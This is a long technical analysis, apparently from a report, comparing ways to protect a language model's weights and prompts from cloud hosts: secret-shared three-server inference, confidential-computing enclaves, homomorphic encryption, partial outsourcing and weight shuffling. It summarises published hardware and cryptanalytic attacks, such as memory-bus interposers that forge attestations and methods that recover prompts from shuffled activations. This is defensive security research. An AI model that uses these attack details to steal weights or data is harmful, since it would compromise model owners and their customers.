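That classifier has to read the prompt, which the arrangement described so far hides from both the operators and the model's owner. Hiding the prompt protects privacy well, but it also prevents anyone from watching for copying or misuse.

An owner who could not read customers' requests would lose a great deal of protection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* lists classifiers that run over Claude's inputs among the safeguards on all of its generally released models. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes how the company found and stopped hacking operations that used Claude, some by suspected state-sponsored groups. If the company had been unable to read any conversations, it would have had little chance of finding them. One purpose of keeping weights secret is to keep such attackers from using a dangerous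 model, and a service that cannot see its customers' requests partly defeats that purpose.

The owner would still know who opened an account, how they pay and how much they use. The American agencies advise companies to look for subscriptions with unusually heavy use, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large company, all of which can be detected without reading prompts. Much of the evidence in Anthropic's February report also came from payment records, network addresses and timing. Such information is useful against a distiller that needs millions of answers, but not against a customer who needs ten answers to plan an attack.

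The servers could also run the classifier on shares, keeping the prompt hidden and revealing only whether to refuse it. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it guards, so it would add little overhead. But it would evaluate each conversation separately. Anthropic gives an example of a distiller's prompt that asks for careful data analysis and looks harmless. It is suspicious only because hundreds of accounts sent tens of thousands of variations of it. With enough effort, the servers could keep hidden counts across accounts, but no analyst could read the flagged conversations to check whether the flags were justified or learn how the distillers had changed their methods.

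The simplest solution is for the owner to run a gateway, a machine of its own through which all requests pass:

1. The customer sends an ordinary encrypted request to the gateway, which decrypts it and runs the usual checks.
2. If the request is acceptable, the gateway splits it into shares and sends them to the three servers.
3. The servers compute on the shares and return shares of the scores.
4. The gateway adds up the shares, picks the next token, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.
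5. It checks the answer and sends the text to the customer.

The gateway needs no accelerators to run the main model. It receives about 3 megabytes of score shares per token for a vocabulary of 128,256, which an ordinary connection can handle. The extra trip per token adds little to the thousands of rounds between the servers. Customers never see the scores, so they can't calculate the last layer from them. Hiding the scores also hinders an operator who tampers with its server and watches the effect through a customer account. The owner also sees all requests in one place, whereas distillers today spread theirs over the owner's own service and several clouds.

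An intruder who took over the gateway could read customers' conversations and query the model without limits, but could not copy the weights, because the gateway doesn't hold them. The owner would have to guard the gateway well and run it on its own premises, since a cloud operator hosting it could read everything passing through.

With a gateway, the cryptography hides the weights and the prompts from the three operators, but customers have to trust the model's owner with their prompts, as most of them do now. That is a small loss for an owner whose aim is to protect the weights, but a serious one for a hospital or law firm that chose the service because nobody could read its requests. An owner could offer such customers a separate service without a gateway, but only after vetting them thoroughly. Carlini and colleagues identified a narrower form of the same conflict. To stop one attacker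 from spreading an extraction attack over many accounts, a provider has to pool records of all its users' queries, which endangers their privacy.

### What secret weights are still worth

Rivals can imitate a model by asking it questions, so an owner may wonder whether hiding the weights is worth the expense. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether stealing weights through queries is a greater threat than distillation. Copying the weights from a server's memory differs from both because it gives the thief the complete model at once.

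Stolen weights contain everything the model can do, including abilities that no distiller has thought to ask about. A thief doesn't have to train anything, so theft is open to groups that could never carry out a distillation campaign. The thief can also use the stolen model to train other models, with complete scores and visible reasoning, and with no accounts the owner can ban. Distillation takes millions of requests through a service that the owner controls. If Anthropic's figures are roughly right, an owner that reads its traffic can make distillation ten to a hundred times less productive. Nothing the owner does after a theft would have a similar effect on the thief.

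The argument for hiding weights is weaker when anyone can buy access to the model. If the American agencies are right that distillation significantly shortens development, rivals can reproduce much of the model's value within months. Hiding the weights then protects a temporary lead and whatever rivals failed to copy. Z.AI's GLM-5.3 suggests how much rivals can copy. According to CNN Chile, Anthropic said Z.AI had distilled cybersecurity skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3, and a US government centre later rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. Nobody has published a test that separates what Z.AI learned from American models from what it developed itself.

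Distilling a model through a three-server service would be slow and expensive. At the 2,000 tokens per exchange assumed above, the 16 million exchanges contained 32 billion tokens. Producing them with all three servers in one building would cost $48 million, at the estimated $1,500 per million tokens for computing alone. With the servers 1 millisecond apart and 10-gigabit connections between them, it would take more than a thousand years. This protects the model only if the owner doesn't also sell it through a faster and cheaper service, which distillers would use instead.

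The owner therefore gains most from hiding the weights of a model that few people may use, such as one with dangerous abilities in biology or hacking. Outsiders can't distil such a model because they can't query it, so copying the weights is the main way to get it. The owner can check each customer in person and read all the prompts at a gateway. The model also produces far fewer tokens than a public service would, so the owner can more easily bear a high cost per token.

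## Confidential computing as the main alternative

Confidential computing lets a single operator run the whole model at close to normal speed. The weights sit in an enclave, a part of the machine that the hardware isolates from the operating system, other programs and administrators. Accelerators inside the enclave compute on readable weights instead of shares. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as separating three roles: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. A model owner who uses an enclave trusts a company such as Intel, AMD or Nvidia to keep the cloud provider out.

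### How the weights get into an enclave

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design in their white paper. The owner first encrypts the weights and stores the encrypted files with the cloud provider. The key stays in a key service, a program that holds keys and uses them only under fixed rules. The following steps then take place whenever a machine starts:

1. The operator's loader program starts the enclave from an image, a file that contains the program that will run the model. The image holds no secrets, so the operator may read it.
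2. The hardware measures the enclave by computing hashes of the boot process, the operating system and the program.
3. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the enclave has the private key needed to read it. The hardware signs a report that contains the hashes and the public key. This signed report is called an attestation.
4. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the hashes match a program the owner has approved.
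5. The key service encrypts the weights' key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The message crosses the operator's network, but the operator can't read it.
6. The enclave uses the key to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

If the operator added a line to the program to write the weights to disk, the hashes would change and the key service would not send the key.

The accelerators are separate devices, so they need their own enclaves and attestations. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov et al., 2026) describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. The GPU signs its attestation report with a key that it creates at start-up, and an identity key built into the device certifies that key. The program verifying the report compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values and checks with Nvidia for revoked certificates. The processor and the GPU then agree on a shared key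 and encrypt everything they send each other.

Checking both devices took 1.16 seconds on average, which hardly matters for a service that runs for weeks. However, the checking software didn't recognise some of the measurements in the GPU's report, and Schambach and colleagues skipped those. That is acceptable in a speed test, but an owner protecting valuable weights would have to check every measurement.

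### Who holds the key

The design is only as safe as the key service, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for it:

- **The cloud provider's own key service.** This is the most convenient choice, because such services can often check attestations already. But the provider could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. So could an intruder who took over the owner's administrator account, by editing the rules to give himself access.
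- **A machine that belongs to the owner.** The provider then has no access to the key, but the owner has to build a secure key service that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult.
- **The enclave itself.** The key never leaves the protected area. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, though, so the key service might have to run without interruption to avoid losing the key.

The first option is unsuitable if the owner wants to hide the weights from the cloud provider. The second also lets the owner keep the key service offline except when a machine needs the key, which gives a thief fewer chances to request it.

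### Trusting the program inside

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program is safe. The program handles the weights unencrypted, so a bug in how it reads a customer's request could expose them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the parties inspect the source code and use a build process that always produces an identical file. Each party can then build its own copy and check that it matches the one in use. They also recommend leaving out every software library the program doesn't need.

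If the owner replaces a flawed version but forgets to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and use the flaw to obtain the weights.

The operator's management software can also undermine an enclave. Schambach and colleagues point out that many clouds run programs through Kubernetes, whose administrators can open a command line inside a confidential machine. Their design releases keys only to the measured application and disables the functions that copy its memory.

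A thief can also copy the encrypted weights and wait for someone to break the encryption or steal the key. One server's shares don't have this weakness if the owner drew them truly at random.

### RAND's advice and its conditions

RAND recommends confidential computing at its two highest security levels, SL4 and SL5. The experts it consulted agreed overwhelmingly that this was an important next step. In mid-2024, RAND considered the technology not yet ready for production, so it asked for it only "when available", and under three conditions:

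- The enclave must include protection against physical attacks. RAND noted that the GPU enclaves of the time did not.
- The key to the weights must be generated inside the enclave and stored only there. This rules out the first two places for the key service.
- The enclave must run only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and it must output nothing except the model's answers.

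RAND doesn't treat an enclave as sufficient. SL4 requires four independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail, and SL5 requires eight. At SL4, the machines that hold the weights must also be isolated from other customers' hardware, at least in a separate room, and no individual or pair may access them without further approval. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not offer this much isolation, though a specially arranged service might.

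RAND's advice and the 2025 design are not independent endorsements. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, says its chief executive co-wrote RAND's report.

### Speed on a single accelerator

Published measurements of the slowdown differ widely.

| | Chrapek and colleagues | Schambach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | One Nvidia H100 NVL, rented from Azure | One Nvidia H200 NVL |
| Model | Llama2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B, with 8-bit weights |
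| Software | vLLM | TensorRT-LLM |
| Loss of throughput | 4–8% | 35–63% |

*Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a loss that would require an owner to use at most 9% more GPUs to serve the same number of customers. With the losses that Schambach and colleagues measured, the owner would need 1.5 to 2.7 times as many GPUs.

Both teams attribute much of the slowdown to traffic between the processor and the GPU. Confidential mode encrypts this traffic and copies it through an extra area of memory, which takes time even if the GPU has little to compute. The loss therefore shrinks when the GPU handles more work at once. Schambach and colleagues measured the 63% loss with one request at a time and the 35% loss with batches of 64. The H200 also works faster on 8-bit numbers, so the fixed overhead makes up more of the total time. This may explain part of the gap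 between the two studies, but measuring how much would require testing both sets of software on the same machine.

Intel and AMD have developed ways to avoid the extra copying, but Nvidia's GPUs did not yet support them when Schambach and colleagues ran their tests. Even a factor of 2.7 is small compared with the earlier estimate for three-server inference, which was more than a hundredfold for a frontier model's matrix work alone.

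### Models spread over many accelerators

Neither test is much evidence about a frontier model, which needs many accelerators connected by fast links. Pattern Labs and Anthropic left the security of these links out of their paper. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia's GPUs, so the GPUs have to send data through the host processors to keep it safe. Combining several confidential machines with one GPU each is also slow, because data moves between them at no more than 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without the protection.

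A rough calculation for Llama 3.1 405B shows why this matters. If the owner splits each matrix across several GPUs, the GPUs have to combine their partial results about twice per layer. Each time, they exchange at least 16,384 values of 2 bytes for every token, which comes to about 8 megabytes over 126 layers. With 100 conversations in a batch, the exchange takes about 0.02 seconds per token at 40 gigabytes a second. At 3 gigabytes a second it takes about 0.28 seconds, a delay customers would notice.

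Nvidia's next generation, which includes the B100, encrypts both NVLink and the GPU's memory. Chrapek and colleagues couldn't measure the overhead because no cloud company offered the B100 in confidential mode at the time. They expected it to be noticeable, since memory encryption had been a major source of overhead on ordinary processors.

Intel processors already encrypt the link between two chips, so tests on them suggest how encrypted links might affect GPUs. Running a Llama2 model in an enclave reduced throughput by 5.5 to 10.7% on one processor and 12.1 to 23.8% on two. Part of the extra loss on two processors came from software that placed data in the wrong processor's memory, which better drivers could fix. If GPUs behave similarly, encrypted links would make confidential computing more expensive than the H100 figures suggest, but still far cheaper than three servers.

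### Who offers enclaves for models

Model owners can already rent confidential computing from cloud providers. Chrapek and colleagues found H100 GPUs available in confidential mode on Azure and Google Cloud, and Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, reports that in May 2025 Google announced support for clusters of them. AWS offers Nitro Enclaves, which rely on hardware that AWS designed.

It is harder to tell which leading models run in enclaves on these clouds. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how to build such a system, but don't state that Anthropic serves Claude this way. As noted earlier, AWS and Microsoft didn't describe how they guard the weights of GPT-6 Astra. Companies often keep security details private, so this doesn't show that the weights are unprotected.

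### Attacks through the memory slot

A cloud operator has physical access to the hardware, and three attacks published in 2025 exploit that kind of access. All three use an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and the motherboard. Intel describes WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, and Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, in which the WireTap researchers extended their work to newer machines.

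| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the device does | Records encrypted memory traffic | Redirects access to memory | Records encrypted memory traffic |
| Processors | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Third-generation Intel Xeon | Newer Intel Xeon; AMD Zen 5 |
| What it exposed | Protected data, including attestation keys | Full reading and writing of protected memory | Intel attestation keys; signing keys in AMD enclaves |
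| GPU attestation | No effect mentioned by Intel | No effect mentioned by Intel | Defeated |

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in how server processors encrypt memory. The same data in the same place always produces the same encrypted value, so an observer who can't read the value can still recognise it when it recurs. Suppose a program uses the next four bits of a secret key to choose which of 16 table entries to look up. An observer who has learned each entry's encrypted form can see which one the program fetches, and so learns those four bits. Intel's earlier enclaves did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The change to simpler encryption raised the limit to a terabyte.

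TEE.fail is also cheap. Chuang and colleagues built their device for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, with tweezers and a simple soldering iron, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. Besides physical access, the attacker needs control of the machine's operating system to steer the relevant data to the module he is watching. An outsider would find it hard to get both, but an operator already has them.

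Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that a fully updated Intel machine's attestations depend on. With it, they could sign an attestation for any program on any computer, even one without an enclave. In the design described above, the key service would receive a valid signature and the approved hashes, then send the key for the weights to an unprotected program. The operator already stores the encrypted weights, so it could then decrypt the whole model.

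Forged attestations also undermined the protection on GPUs. Chuang and colleagues presented an attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as if it came from their own GPU. This let them pass Nvidia's check while running GPU programs, including the software behind a chat service, without any protection. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article from October 2025, this worked because Nvidia's attestations did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. Nvidia could presumably correct that, but a GPU's attestation would still be of limited use if an attacker could forge the attestation of the processor next to it.

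Chuang and colleagues mainly attacked blockchain services and did not try to steal a commercial model's weights. But in one service, every participating machine held the same master key in its enclave, and the researchers extracted that key directly. A key that decrypts a model's weights would be vulnerable to the same kind of attack.

### What the chip makers reply

Intel and AMD consider these attacks outside what their enclaves are meant to prevent. Intel cited a 2021 document that already excluded them, and didn't plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that newer processors have an optional feature that detects changes to memory and gives some protection against attacks like Battering RAM. Intel took the same position on *TEE.fail* (2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no software update can change the memory encryption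 in existing processors.

AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no countermeasures to TEE.fail. It gave the same answer in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* about an attack that misdirects memory access on its processors. AMD did release fixes, from December 2025, for a flaw that let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip that manages AMD's enclaves, although *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also calls this attack out of scope.

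The chip makers' position is reasonable if the customer trusts the data centre. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on a forum for Ethereum researchers, points out that a stranger can't walk into Google's data centre and attach devices to the servers' memory. But according to the same post, the attack takes 15 minutes and an insider could carry it out.

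The exclusion removes much of the protection that an enclave was supposed to give a model owner who doesn't trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues note that manufacturers rely on the operator for physical security, even though many customers use enclaves so that they don't have to trust the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, as aiming to make attacks by a machine's operator economically unattractive. The cost of a $1,000 device would do little to deter an operator from stealing a leading model. Because of TEE.fail, nearly all commercially available server enclaves also fail RAND's first condition.

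The available countermeasures mostly protect against people other than the cloud operator. Since the researchers reported the attack, some services have begun to check that a machine is in a known data centre, or to accept attestations only from a list of approved processors. Without such a list, a key stolen from any vulnerable machine of the right type, including one the thief bought, could be enough to fool a key service. With the list, the thief needs access to one of the approved processors, which the cloud operator already has.

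### Attacks that need no device

Some attacks on enclaves need only software. Unmitigated Risk lists CacheWarp (2023) as the first software-only attack to defeat the tamper protection of AMD's enclaves. It also lists HyperTheft (2024), which extracted model weights by observing encrypted memory. In February 2025, Google reported a weakness in AMD's processors that let attackers load malicious microcode, the low-level software inside the chip. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, unlike the weakness in memory encryption that TEE.fail exploits, but an update can't recover weights that were already stolen.

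A system called TDXRay lets the software that hosts an Intel enclave track which parts of memory the enclave uses. In a document also titled *TDXRay*, AMD describes such tracking as already known and outside the protection it offers, and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secrets. Such tracking probably endangers prompts more than weights, because a model reads its matrices in the same order whatever numbers they contain, but which row of the embedding table it reads depends on the customer's words. In a mixture-of-experts model, memory use could also reveal which experts the model chose.

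### One machine or two operators

An enclave can fail at a single site, through a stolen attestation key, a flaw in the chip or program, or someone with access to the hardware. Three servers fail when someone combines the shares of any two. The practical difference depends on the attacker:

| Attacker | Enclave at one operator | Three servers without enclaves |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator with remote access | Needs a flaw in the enclave or its program | Can copy one server's shares, which are useless alone |
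| Technician who can open the machine | May be able to obtain the weights | Can copy one server's shares |
| The operator's management | May be able to obtain the weights | Needs help from a second operator or its staff |
| A state | Needs power over the operator or the chip maker | Needs power over two operators |
| A thief with the owner's deployment account | Needs the power to change the key service's rules | Can obtain the weights if the account reaches two servers |

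Enclaves work best against the first attacker, because far fewer people at a cloud company can open a machine unobserved than can log in to one. If an enclave reduced the yearly chance of theft at one operator from 5% to 1%, the weights would be safer there than on the three servers in the earlier illustration, where the total risk was 1.7%. So splitting the weights isn't always safer than protecting them well in one place.

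Three-server inference has an advantage over an enclave if the owner thinks the operator itself might want the weights. The enclave's protection would then depend on the operator guarding the hardware against its own staff, acting on its own orders. With three servers, an operator that opens its machine and copies everything still has only random numbers. The owner also doesn't have to trust the chip maker, and the method works on chips that have no enclave.

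AWS designs the Nitro System and runs the machines that use it, so an owner who relies on Nitro Enclaves trusts one company as both chip maker and operator. The outside examination of AWS's claims doesn't change that. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are independent of the cloud companies, but all three are American, so an owner worried about the American government gains little by choosing between them.

A flaw in a widely used chip also affects every site that uses it. If an owner runs a model in 20 data centres with the same processors, a thief needs to exploit the flaw at only one of them. The three operators in three-server inference would share the flaw too if they all used the same chips, but the thief would have to exploit it at two of them.

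Enclaves have two practical advantages besides speed. The owner's safety classifiers can run inside the enclave and read the prompts, which the operator still isn't meant to see. Enclaves also make it easier to look for customers copying the model through its answers, because a program can read the text, though neither enclaves nor three-server inference prevents such copying.

The second advantage is that an enclave sends out little besides text, so the owner can limit how much data the machine sends. At SL4, RAND recommends hardware limits on all data leaving the protected machines and suggests a yearly total of about 5% of the weights' size. A thief would then need many years to copy a large model over the network. Three-server inference can't work under such a limit because each server has to send the others about 1.4 gigabytes per token for a model like Llama 3.1 405B. A server holding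 6.5 terabytes of shares would use up its yearly allowance after about 230 tokens.

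## Encryption, partial outsourcing and other alternatives

Three-server inference needs operators that do not collude, and an enclave requires trust in its chip maker. Several other methods avoid one or both of these requirements. An owner comparing them needs to know what the host can see, whom the owner must still trust, and how much the model would cost to run.

### Computing on encrypted numbers

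Homomorphic encryption lets a single host calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can read. In *Cerium*, Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that this secrecy is mathematical. It doesn't require trusting the hardware or assuming that servers won't collude.

In a toy version, the owner keeps a secret number, 100,003. To encrypt the weight 7, it adds a random multiple of 100 and a random multiple of the secret number, for example 7 + 200 + 12 × 100,003 = 1,200,243. It encrypts the input 5 in the same way, as 5 + 300 + 31 × 100,003 = 3,100,398. The host multiplies the two encrypted numbers and gets 3,721,230,996,714. The owner divides this by 100,003, which leaves a remainder of 63,135. The last two digits of the remainder are the answer, 35.

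The remainder equals 207 × 305, so the multiplication has greatly enlarged the random part, called noise. After one more such multiplication, the noise would exceed the secret number and the answer would be wrong. Real schemes hide numbers in large polynomials but have the same problem, so the host must regularly reduce the noise in a slow step called bootstrapping. Processing one prompt with Llama 3 8B takes 5,890 of these steps.

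Jayashankar and colleagues' system takes 43 seconds on eight Nvidia B200 GPUs to produce the first token after a 128-token prompt. A single B200 takes 0.02 seconds without encryption, so the encrypted version uses about 17,000 times as much GPU time. They measured only the first token and left generating later tokens efficiently to future work.

The system encrypts only the prompt. The host holds the weights unencrypted, so the method doesn't help an owner who wants to hide them. PUMA took 200 seconds for a much shorter prompt on three servers without GPUs, but it hid the weights as well.

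If the weights were encrypted too, a single host would see little more than the architecture and the length of the text, but the weights would take far more storage. Even plain weights have to be converted to polynomials before the host can combine them with an encrypted prompt. For Llama 3 8B, this turns about 16 gigabytes of weights into 112 terabytes. Jayashankar and colleagues compress these to 982 gigabytes, because their layout repeats the same values many times. Encrypted values look random, so this compression wouldn't work on them, and each takes two polynomials instead of one.

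With the same layout, the encrypted weights would therefore take about 224 terabytes, over 100 times the main memory of the machine in the test. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 11,000 terabytes. A layout with less repetition would save space but add computation. Multiplying two encrypted numbers is also slower than multiplying an encrypted number by a plain one. No one appears to have run a language model of even 8 billion weights this way.

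The owner would also have to decrypt every answer on its own machine and guard the key as carefully as the weights, because anyone who stole the key could decrypt the encrypted weights on the host's disks.

### Keeping the valuable part at home

SLIP, a system by Refael and colleagues, gives the host most of the weights unencrypted and keeps a small, valuable part on a machine the owner trusts. It chooses that part with singular value decomposition, the method Carlini and colleagues used to separate strong patterns in a table from weak ones.

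Suppose a layer's weight matrix has the rows (11, 9) and (9, 11). It is the sum of a strong pattern, in which all four values are 10, and a weak one with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The trusted machine keeps the strong pattern and the host gets the weak one. Each pattern takes little storage because one column and one row of numbers determine all its values. In a matrix with 16,384 rows and columns, the 100 strongest patterns take about 3.3 million numbers, compared with 268 million for the whole matrix.

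To keep the host from solving for the missing part, the trusted machine masks what it sends:

1. The layer's input is (3, 1). The trusted machine adds a random mask, (50, 20), and sends (53, 21).
2. The host multiplies this by its part of the weights and returns (32, −32).
3. The trusted machine worked out in advance that the mask alone would produce (30, −30). It subtracts this and gets (2, −2).
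4. It multiplies the original input by its own part, which gives (40, 40), and adds the two results. The sum, (42, 38), is the layer's correct output.

The trusted machine then computes the nonlinear function and starts the next layer. The real protocol works modulo a large prime, so a masked input is equally likely to be any value.

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) prove that the host learns nothing from these messages beyond the prompt, the answer and its own part of the weights, however much computing power it has. They also prove that the trusted machine can catch a host that returns false results. The trusted machine multiplies the host's part of the weights by secret random lists of numbers in advance, which lets it check each result with a few multiplications. With k lists, a prime p and L layers, a wrong answer goes undetected with probability at most L/pᵏ.

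Both proofs concern the messages, but the security of the whole system also depends on a "safe" split, in which the exposed part gives a thief no real advantage over someone who can only query the model. Nobody has proved that language models can be split safely. Refael and colleagues hypothesize that they can, and support this with experiments. They report that the exposed part was of little use on its own and that retraining it restored only some of the lost performance. A thief with more data or a better retraining method might recover more, and the owner could not take back weights that were already exposed.

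Preparing the masks also takes a lot of computation. The trusted machine has to multiply each mask by the host's part of the weights, which is the same calculation it was meant to outsource. Every token needs a new mask, so the owner has to do about as much matrix work as if it ran the model itself, though it can do this at quiet times. The host can't do this work, because it would then know the masks. A second host could, but the owner would again need two hosts that don't collude.

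Reusing masks would save this work, but it would reveal the differences between the hidden values, as reusing shares does. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) examines weaknesses in related systems, which keep the trusted part in an enclave and prepare their noise in advance.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the two machines would exchange about 33 million numbers per token, or 0.26 gigabytes at 8 bytes each, in roughly 500 round trips. With a delay of 1 millisecond in each direction, those trips would add about one second per token. Three servers would exchange about 5.3 gigabytes per token in at least 11,600 rounds. In the two-machine setup, sending the host's replies alone would cost about $8,000 per million tokens at $0.05 per gigabyte. That is less than the $210,000 estimated for three clouds, but 400 times the list price of Claude Opus 5.5.

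The host also sees the prompt and the answer, while the three servers see neither. SLIP was designed for owners who want to run models on customers' laptops or phones, where much of the computing is free to the owner. It makes less sense for owners who must pay a cloud for the outsourced part and still do the preparation on their own machines.

### Shuffling the weights

Other methods disguise the weights by changing their order. In STIP, the owner shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix and gives the host the shuffled model. The customer's device converts the prompt into the values the model starts with, puts them in the matching order and sends them to the host. The neuron in the earlier example had inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1. If both pairs swap places, the result is still 3 × (−1) + 2 × 0.5 = −2. Each matrix produces its output in the order the next one needs, and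 customers know only the first and last orders.

The host runs ordinary software at almost normal speed. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues report in *STIP* that they used the system for three months on their own model with 70 billion weights. It processed more than 100 million tokens, and responses took 12% longer than without protection.

*PermLLM* (2024) uses shuffling only for the nonlinear functions. The model's provider and the user multiply matrices on shares, using random numbers prepared by a third party. One of them then computes the nonlinear functions on shuffled plain values. *PermLLM* reports inference within 3 seconds over a wide-area network for a model with about 6 billion weights.

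Like the shuffling defences described earlier, both designs rely on the huge number of possible orders.

### Recovering the prompts

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that a host can read a prompt without guessing the original order of the shuffled values. The attack applies to open models, whose weights the host knows. Two different prompts practically never produce the same activations, so the host can try every token in the vocabulary as the first token, run the model on each, and compare the results with the values it received. It can do this despite the shuffling because sorting both lists by size puts them in the same order. Once the host has found the first token, it moves on to the second.

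For a 100-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256, the attack takes at most 12.8 million trials. Trying every possible prompt would take a 511-digit number of trials. Ritual, the company where the researchers developed the attack, reports in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference* that it is about 100% accurate and runs in a few minutes. According to Ritual's *Cascade*, the attack broke STIP, PermLLM and a third scheme, Centaur, which Pal describes in *Privacy Challenges in the Age of Open Weights Large Language Models* as a combination of the other two.

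Yuan and colleagues don't seem to have replied to the attack. The version of their paper that appeared at a security conference in February 2026, months after the attack became public, doesn't cite or address it.

### A shuffled model still works

The attack on prompts assumes that the host already has the weights, so it doesn't show whether shuffling can keep weights secret. The more basic weakness for an owner is that a consistently shuffled model gives the same answers as the original, so a thief has no reason to restore the original order.

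Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which they call "model functionality leakage". To run the shuffled model, the host needs only the program that converts text into shuffled values and the order in which the output scores arrive. Every customer has both, so the host can get them by opening an account.

As a remedy, they put the conversion program and three other small steps into an enclave, which makes responses up to 9.4% slower. The enclave also multiplies each token's values by a fresh random number. In a test on the smallest GPT-2, an attacker who retrained the shuffled model could only lower its perplexity to 919, compared with 31 for the original model and 538 for a new model trained from scratch.

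The owner now has to trust an enclave again, and the random multiplication may not be enough. Yuan and colleagues concede that it leaves the angles between the tokens' lists of values unchanged, but argue that this doesn't help an attacker who never sees the unshuffled values. But an attacker may not need those, because the shuffled model takes shuffled values as its input. An operator could send every token in the vocabulary through a customer account, record the proportions of the values that leave the enclave, and perhaps build its own conversion table. The operator would also have to work out a small set of weights that stay in the enclave. No one seems to have tried this attack.

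The attack by Li and colleagues described earlier is a more direct threat to designs like *PermLLM*, because it recovered the weights of small models from shuffled activations.

Other researchers have studied ways to disguise weights on customers' own devices, where an enclave works with an untrusted graphics chip. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) lists many such schemes. Most shuffle the weights, scale them, or add a mask with a simple structure. One changes only about 0.002% of the weights and keeps the true values in the enclave.

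Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Game of Arrows*, found a weakness shared by such schemes. If the owner scales a list of weights from (3, 4) to (30, 40), the numbers change but the direction of the arrow they describe stays the same. An attacker can match these directions with those in a related public model to undo the disguise. The same team proposed a defence that rotates the arrows before shuffling them, but *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke it.

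These schemes keep failing because the enclave must be able to undo the disguise with much less work than the multiplication it hands over. That rules out thoroughly random transformations and leaves a structure for attackers to find. *SLIM* concludes that no existing scheme is both fast and secure, and proposes a new one. An owner should wait to use it until others have tried to break it. Shares drawn at random have no such structure, which is why three servers need so much traffic to compute with them.

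### Shares inside enclaves

An owner can also combine the two main methods by running each of the three servers inside an enclave. An administrator who logs in to a server then can't read its shares, and two operators must each break into their own hardware before they can collude. Attestation also lets the owner check that each server runs a program that erases its old shares after a refresh, which outsiders couldn't otherwise verify.

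The gain depends on how independent the enclaves are. In the earlier illustration, an enclave reduced the yearly risk at one operator from 5% to 1%. With three such servers, the chance that at least two fall independently in the same year is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0003

or 0.03%. The 1% chance of a common cause brings the total to just over 1%, so the three servers would be no safer than a single enclave. If the combination also cut the common cause to 0.2%, the total would be about 0.23%.

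Two measures described earlier could reduce the common cause: a public log of the programs the enclaves may run, and processors from different makers, as in Signal's system.

Servers with processors from different makers are less independent than they look, though. The TEE.fail attack worked on both Intel and AMD processors with the same cheap device. The confidential accelerators described earlier all come from Nvidia, so three servers that use them would share a supplier even if their processors came from different makers.

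Even when the servers run in attested enclaves, the protocol needs protection against cheating so that an attacker still has to break two enclaves. Attestation stops a program from cheating only while its enclave is secure. With the faster semi-honest protocol, an operator that broke its own enclave could falsify messages and study the effect through a customer account, without needing a second server.

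Running three-server inference inside enclaves doesn't reduce its traffic, communication rounds or storage. It adds overhead, because every message has to leave one enclave and enter another. No one appears to have measured a language model's performance in this arrangement.

### Machines the owner controls

The simplest option is for the owner to run the model on its own machines, where no outside host sees the weights or the prompts. The owner then has to trust its staff, its suppliers and, if it rents data centre space, its landlord. It also has to guard the building.

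The hardware costs much less than what three servers need. Pal put the price of an H100 at about $25,000 in 2025. At that price, the 11 needed to hold Llama 3.1 405B would cost $275,000, and the 246 needed to hold its shares on three servers would cost about $6.2 million. Both totals exclude networking, power and guards.

An owner could also run one of the three servers itself and rent the other two. The operators of the rented servers would then be the only pair that could collude. But the owner's server would need 82 accelerators, enough to hold seven copies of the unprotected model.

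Cloud companies still have advantages that a developer can't easily match, especially spare capacity and data centres in many countries. Developer-owned machines therefore suit a model with few users better than a popular public service.

As with an enclave, the owner can limit outgoing data. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 812 gigabytes, so RAND's suggested yearly limit of 5% of the weights' size would be about 41 gigabytes. At 4 bytes per token, that is enough for about 10 billion tokens, which would sell for about $200,000 at the list price of Claude Opus 5.5. A popular service would reach the limit quickly, but a model with restricted access might never reach it.

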